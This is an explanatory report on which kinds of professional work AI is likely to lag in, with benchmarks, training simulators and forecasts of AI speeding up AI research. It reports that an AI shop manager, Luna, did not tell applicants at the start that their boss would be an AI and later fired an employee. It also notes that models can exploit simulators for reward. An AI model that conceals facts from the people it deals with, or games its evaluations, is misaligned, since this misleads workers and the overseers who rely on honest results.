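Models may need far less practice than that, because they can learn from past experiments. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from structures scientists had already measured. Reading papers, designing experiments and analysing data also take up much of a scientist's time, and AI can do all of these without a laboratory. The physical obstacle therefore applies mainly to finding out whether a new idea is right. It slows human scientists too, so it limits how fast AI can improve with practice more than how AI compares with people today.

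### A tax return and a team

Preparing a tax return and managing a team are both ordinary office work, but the obstacles affect them very differently. The comparison below is illustrative and assumes a typical individual return and a team of eight.

| Obstacle | Preparing a tax return | Managing a team |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | Software can recalculate a draft many times before anyone files it | An apology may not repair the harm from an unfair dismissal |
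| Late results | A tester can compare a practice return with a correct one at once | A bad hire may take a year to become obvious |
| Long projects | A few weeks of work, with last year's return as a guide | Years of promises, conflicts and favours |
| Unwritten knowledge | Most facts are in documents, and the client can supply the rest | Who is about to resign, and who works badly together |
| Disagreement | The law settles most entries, though some are open to argument | Good managers disagree about how strict to be |
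| People's reactions | Matter mostly when the client has to answer questions | Affect almost every decision |
| Physical experiments | None | None, though the manager may need to meet people in person |

Tax preparation is becoming easier to test. DAPLab's *TaxLab* sets out the law for each field of a return, so testers can build a correct return for comparison. DAPLab's *TaxBench*, which is still in development, will also test whether an AI asks for missing information.

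AI's scores on tax tests nevertheless vary widely. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the best models correctly calculated fewer than a third of returns. By September 2026, the leading model on Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, a test of corporate tax research, scored 77.6%. The benchmark's top score for calculations was 88.0%, but no model exceeded 74% for preparing forms or working out which rulings apply. On Surge AI's test of tax work, GPT-6 Astra passed fewer than 5% of attempts.

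None of these obstacles prevents developers from giving a model millions of practice tax returns, so a low score today is a poor guide to which work will lag longest. Accounting Today's *AI can't do accounting?*, an opinion article, argues that tests also underrate AI because they ask one model for a finished return, whereas working systems divide the job among several agents, including one that reviews the result.

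In the best-known test of AI as a manager, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 to set up and run a small shop in San Francisco, including managing two employees. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna hired both but did not tell them at the start of their interviews that their only boss would be an AI. Luna also failed to schedule anyone for opening day, though it persuaded one of them to come in at the last minute. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna later decided to dismiss an employee.

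A checklist could easily prevent the scheduling mistake. It is much harder to judge whether the dismissal was right, and no training program could replay the following year with the employee still there. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is nevertheless "quite sure" that AI will have the abilities a manager needs, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). One shop with two employees is too little evidence to show whether he is right.

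### Making more work checkable

Developers can make work easier to check by having experts write a scoring guide, building a simulator, or using AI to create tasks with easily verified answers.

VADE, the system that Chen and colleagues used to create finance and law tasks, uses the last approach. It works because an analyst has to find the right evidence among many documents, while a checker can start with that evidence. By November 2026, VADE had created tasks in four fields, and Chen and colleagues trained a small model on successful solutions in each.

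| Field | Tasks in first set | Best model's pass rate | Small model: new tasks passed, before and after training | Small model: required points met, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1,000 | 66.4% | 0 and 0 of 75 | 40.8% and 54.8% |
| Law | 372 | 66.0% | 1 and 8 of 63 | 27.6% and 44.7% |
| Energy | 85 | 59.8% | 0 and 2 of 25 | 43.6% and 67.9% |
| Medicine | 85 | 73.4% | 0 and 3 of 23 | 46.9% and 53.8% |

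The small model still failed most tasks, but it met more of the requirements in every field. This is good evidence that developers can create useful training tasks outside mathematics and programming without having experts write each one.

VADE can only include questions whose answers can be determined from its sources. Its medicine tasks cover subjects such as clinical trials, safety and labelling, which are very different from treating a patient. In law, Claude Opus 5 passed 76.0% of research tasks but only 41.7% of drafting tasks. Graders can use a scoring guide to check whether a legal brief includes what it must, but not whether it would persuade a judge.

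*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes a larger effort, with 16,665 simulated office tasks in 40 fields. Experts first describe how they do a piece of work. For example, a teacher might explain how to mark a test, group the mistakes and write explanations for the students. Software then collects real files that suit the work, an average of 42 per task, and extracts facts from them. It uses those facts to write the assignment and the checks for grading it. Programs check exact details, and an AI judge grades the rest.

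Training on these tasks raised a small model's score from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval, the test of office documents, and from 5.0 to 21.3 on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. But that model had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so some of the gain may have come from learning to use tools and follow instructions. The GDPval score of a second model that already had these skills rose only from 79.4 to 82.4.

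In a smaller experiment, a model trained on solutions chosen by both kinds of check passed 11.4% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, compared with 4.8% for models trained on solutions chosen by only one kind. Work that is only partly checkable can therefore still provide useful training.

Expert guidance can also help while a model is answering. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, steered small models with experts' scoring criteria and improved their answers to complex clinical questions by up to 26.5%. The models had the criteria while answering, so the gain shows that they could follow expert advice but not that they had learned to work without it. In engineering design, the researchers had a model make many attempts and chose the attempt it finished with the least uncertainty. This improved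 results by 20% over a single attempt without using a verifier. The method fails when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

Simulators could extend training to business and management. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year of running an online shop, using 98,843 real product records, with some feedback arriving quickly and some much later. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year in an IT company, where AI agents pass goals down a hierarchy and depend on one another's work.

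A model may learn to exploit a simulator instead of learning the job. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu criticised earlier simulations in which a language model played the suppliers, because that model could reward an agent for unrealistic promises. Claude Fable 5 came close to a perfect score in the simulated *StoreBench* store, yet the newer Fable 5.2 lost money in real businesses. Part of that gap is because starting a business from nothing is harder than running an existing shop. The rest may be because real customers are less predictable than simulated ones.

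Office documents, financial analysis and legal research are therefore likely to catch up sooner than one would expect from the seven obstacles alone. Strategy, policy and management are likely to benefit less, because a simulator for them has to be built on assumptions about how people and economies behave.

### Capability lag and adoption lag

The obstacles above cause a capability lag, a delay before AI can do a kind of work well. Organisations may then take more time to start using it, which is an adoption lag. If few law firms let AI argue cases, either lag could be the reason.

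Luna's shop has examples of both. Forgetting to schedule staff was a failure of ability. But people signed the lease, and Andon Labs is the employees' formal employer. An AI could be an excellent manager and still need a person or company to take legal responsibility.

Licensing can also delay the use of AI. A court that admits only licensed lawyers will turn away an AI however well it argues. A hospital may keep a doctor in charge so that it's clear who is liable for a mistake. Customers also differ in how much they trust AI, though their trust doesn't affect its accuracy. Fortune reports that Millennials and members of Gen Z are among the most likely to trust AI to help with their taxes. Some people also want to keep certain work for humans. One contributor to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* urges professionals to set clear boundaries instead of accepting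 that AI will do much of their work.

Sanderson predicts that teaching will be one of the most stable careers, for reasons that involve both kinds of lag. He thinks good teachers coach and mentor students, which goes far beyond explaining. He also expects parents to keep paying for human teachers, which they might do even if an AI taught better.

Adoption can also affect capability. If hospitals or courts keep AI out, developers get less feedback from real cases, so models may improve more slowly at that work. But organisations sometimes adopt AI before it is ready, as Luna's employees saw on opening day.

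### The fields ranked

The ranking below covers only capability and is based on how hard it would be to give a model many realistic attempts with reliable feedback. Running a business ranks below public policy because developers can test AI in hundreds of small companies, while a country has only one economy. The order in the middle is uncertain, and parts of a job can rank far from the job as a whole. For example, legal research belongs near the bottom.

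| Rank | Work | Main reasons to lag | Evidence of a lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public policy and long-term strategy | Results take years, people disagree about goals, and there are no retries | Thin for policy, where the case rests on reasoning; business simulations offer some support for strategy |
| 2 | Managing people and running a business | Unwritten knowledge, people's reactions and delayed results | Moderate: several simulations and a few small real trials, but no matched human scores |
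| 3 | Experimental science | Physical tests are slow | Thin: the delay is real, but its effect on AI's ability is unclear |
| 4 | Literary writing | Readers disagree, and AI is a poor judge of insight | Thin: informed opinion and an experiment with flashcards |
| 5 | Litigation and negotiation | Opponents react, and each case happens once | Thin for real outcomes; better for legal research and drafting |
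| 6 | Teaching | Each student thinks differently, and motivation takes time to measure | Thin: mostly the opinions of Sanderson and Patel |
| 7 | Persuasive writing | People's reactions matter, but sales and clicks measure them quickly | Thin: one small test with real advertisements |
| 8 | Tax preparation | Few, apart from missing information and disputed rules | Good evidence of current weakness, but little reason to expect it to last |

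## How long might other fields lag?

Forecasts of when AI will catch up in the rest of professional work range from 2027 to after 2040. They differ partly because they use different end points, and AI could be able to do a job years before organisations let it. The rest of the range comes from disagreement about whether AI that is very good at mathematics and code can speed up AI research enough to close the gaps in other fields. There is fair evidence of a speed-up on well-specified tasks, but very little for the work most likely to lag.

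### What each forecaster expects to happen

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, gives the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Only this broader milestone would end the lag, because it covers strategy and management as well as code. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

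Zvi Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress but is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

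In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Jacob Hilton forecast that most office work could plausibly trail mathematics by two to five years or more. He thought developers already had nearly everything they needed to train AI on mathematics, but might need several years to collect feedback from long, real-world projects. During the lag, AI would still do worse than people at most office jobs, and the world economy would grow by less than 10% a year.

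Hilton also doubted that AI would automate more than a few percent of the economy by 2033. AI companies' revenue in 2025 was about 0.01% of world output. If it grew tenfold in four years, as OpenAI projected for itself, and tenfold again in the next four, it would reach about 1% by 2033. Revenue is only a rough guide to automation, because customers keep some of the value that AI creates.

He deliberately left AI speeding up AI research out of his forecast, though he considered it a serious possibility over the same period. His forecast therefore doesn't contradict the AI Futures Project's, which depends on that speedup.

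The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate that Patel published, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. In such an explosion, AI would rapidly improve AI until it was better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, with even odds of it coming earlier or later. Full automation goes further than matching experts, so this date and Patel's 2030 could both be right.

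Robin Hanson, who doubts that mathematics teaches an AI much about other jobs, guesses that AI will take decades to spread through most of the economy. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give no date. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, so they expect a lag in both capability and adoption.

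| Forecaster | End point | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Hilton | AI no longer does worse than people at most office jobs | Two to five years or more after mathematics, without AI speeding up AI research |
| Erdil | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |
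| Hanson | AI spreads through most of the economy | Decades |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Institutions adapt to AI | No date |

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The earliest dates depend on a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the ability to complete long coding tasks matters more than mathematical ability for starting this loop (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). If so, the Riemann proof is weaker evidence for the loop than AI's work inside the companies that build it.

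The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

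The estimate draws on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may understate its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

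METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, its speed-up is about 1.7 times, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use.

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. But even if they were accurate, they would be compatible with a doubling of overall progress. If AI makes a share a of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by:

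1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast, but the other half, waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI made the first half instant, the overall pace would only double. A larger speedup would require AI to speed up the other half too.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR understood AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. METR found no evidence that a shortage of data, computing or better algorithms would block further progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times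 during the study.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

OpenAI also reports that AI is helping its research, but its figures suggest a smaller acceleration. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its measures of research activity, such as the amount of code written.

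*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, and even that difference is uncertain because the two figures cover different periods and models.

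People still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's researchers named core ideas for the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

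Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and organisational investment.

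In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). AI may have become more useful in the weeks after the October account, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help that did not raise the overall rate of progress. The October account deserves more weight for now because it rests on measurements.

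AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, though the amount is uncertain. The other two companies' measurements don't yet show as large a speedup.

### Would faster research close the other gaps?

Suppose AI is four years behind in business strategy at the old rate of progress. If AI research doubles in speed and every skill benefits equally, the wait falls to two years. If only well-specified tasks benefit, the wait is still four years, while AI's lead in mathematics grows.

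METR's estimate can't be used to tell these cases apart. It covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define (Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A doubling limited to well-specified tasks would match what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect.

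Some of the benefit would probably spread to other fields. Researchers could use the extra speed to build better simulators and graders, or to find methods that learn from fewer examples. One commenter on Hilton's essay argued that an AI far better than people at easily checked work could do much of the coding and some of the small experiments in AI research. The commenter thought fully automating the engineering might triple the pace of AI progress, but accepted that AI might be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years while doing worse than people at most office jobs.

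Faster research can't shorten every delay. If a model needs to learn from how a two-year project turned out, the result takes two years however quickly the lab works. If research caused all of Hilton's lag of two to five years, doubling its speed would cut the lag to between one and two and a half years. But Hilton expected much of the time to go to collecting feedback from the real world, which would speed up less.

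The feedback loop also depends on what forecasters call "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing. This skill is hard to check. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better at it than AI. If AI surpasses them, the loop could speed up greatly. Surpassing them would also be good evidence that AI can learn the kind of judgement that strategy and management require.

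Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when AI will surpass the best researchers:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
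| Extending employees' estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods behind them are not independent. Most rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures, so an error in either would shift several dates at once. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Either something unlikely happened or the model was wrong, and if it was wrong, its fastest runs are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

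### Does the surprise in mathematics apply elsewhere?

Many forecasters expected mathematics to take longer. Terence Tao had guessed that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved around 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved in 2026.

Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one happening doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Suppose you initially think the true chance was equally likely to be 10% or 50%, with 50% meaning the superforecasters underrated AI. The event is five times as likely in the second case, so after it happens the odds are five to one that they underrated AI. This is a large change from even odds, but it is based on one question about mathematics.

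Other people's forecasts were closer. In February 2025, the writer L Rudolf L published a scenario in which Google DeepMind's AI solves a Millennium problem in 2025 or 2026, with little immediate effect outside mathematics. A commenter on Hilton's essay offered to bet, at a probability of at least 50%, that there would be superhuman AI mathematicians by the end of 2026. Hilton thought AI might become vastly superhuman at mathematics within four to eight years. AI still fails on most of the Erdős conjectures in Epoch AI's test, so it has not clearly met his strict definition, but in little more than a year it came much closer than his dates suggest.

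Forecasters have also underestimated AI outside mathematics, which is the best reason to expect similar errors in other fields. For example, thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People may also judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people, which could mislead them in any field.

Strategy and management don't allow the easy retries and exact checking that helped AI in mathematics. A forecaster who underestimated how much those advantages would help may not have underestimated AI's ability to manage.

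Forecasts about AI in general have also been wrong in both directions. *AI 2027* depicted superintelligence arriving in 2027. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, brought forward his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027. These dates are for different milestones, but the group has changed its forecasts by years within months, so it can't know any of the dates precisely.

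The surprise in mathematics is therefore a good reason to move forecasts earlier for work that AI can retry and check. For public policy and long-term strategy, it is mainly a reason to be less certain about the forecasts.

### What to look for by the end of 2028

The Remote Labor Index is an early test of well-specified work outside mathematics. The best agent's score on its freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months. The score will reach 90% around September 2027 if the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, or around March 2028 if the score rises in a straight line. The last few projects may be much harder than the rest, and freelance projects with a clear brief are not whole jobs. But a score still near 50% at the end of 2028 would be strong evidence against the fastest forecasts.

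The forecasts have different implications for the next two years:

| Forecast | What it implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | By the end of 2027, AI alone is probably worth more to a leading lab than the best human researchers without AI | People still supply most core research ideas in 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028 | Its agents still need people to define each task |
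| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers by about the end of 2028 | Leading researchers still choose clearly better experiments in blind comparisons |
| Hilton | Counting from the Riemann proof, AI still trails people at most office jobs until at least late 2028 | AI does most office jobs as well as people by 2027, without AI having sped up AI research |
| Erdil | About an 80% chance of no intelligence explosion before 2029 | AI surpasses experts in every field by the end of 2028 |
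| Hanson | Most occupations change slowly | AI takes over much of the work in many unrelated occupations |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | AI improves faster at checkable work than at open-ended work, and organisations change more slowly than AI does | Open-ended work catches up, or organisations reorganise around each new model within months |

AI has almost no room to improve on a saturated mathematics benchmark, so rising scores on business tasks will seem to close the gap between the two fields even if AI is still improving faster at mathematics. A fair comparison needs mathematics problems that AI still mostly fails to solve, such as Erdős's conjectures.

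The AI Futures Project's milestone is also hypothetical, because no lab has to choose between its AI and its human researchers. Asking the researchers behind each new model who or what came up with its main ideas would be a practical substitute, as OpenAI's interviews suggest. Other labs could ask the same question and publish the answers.
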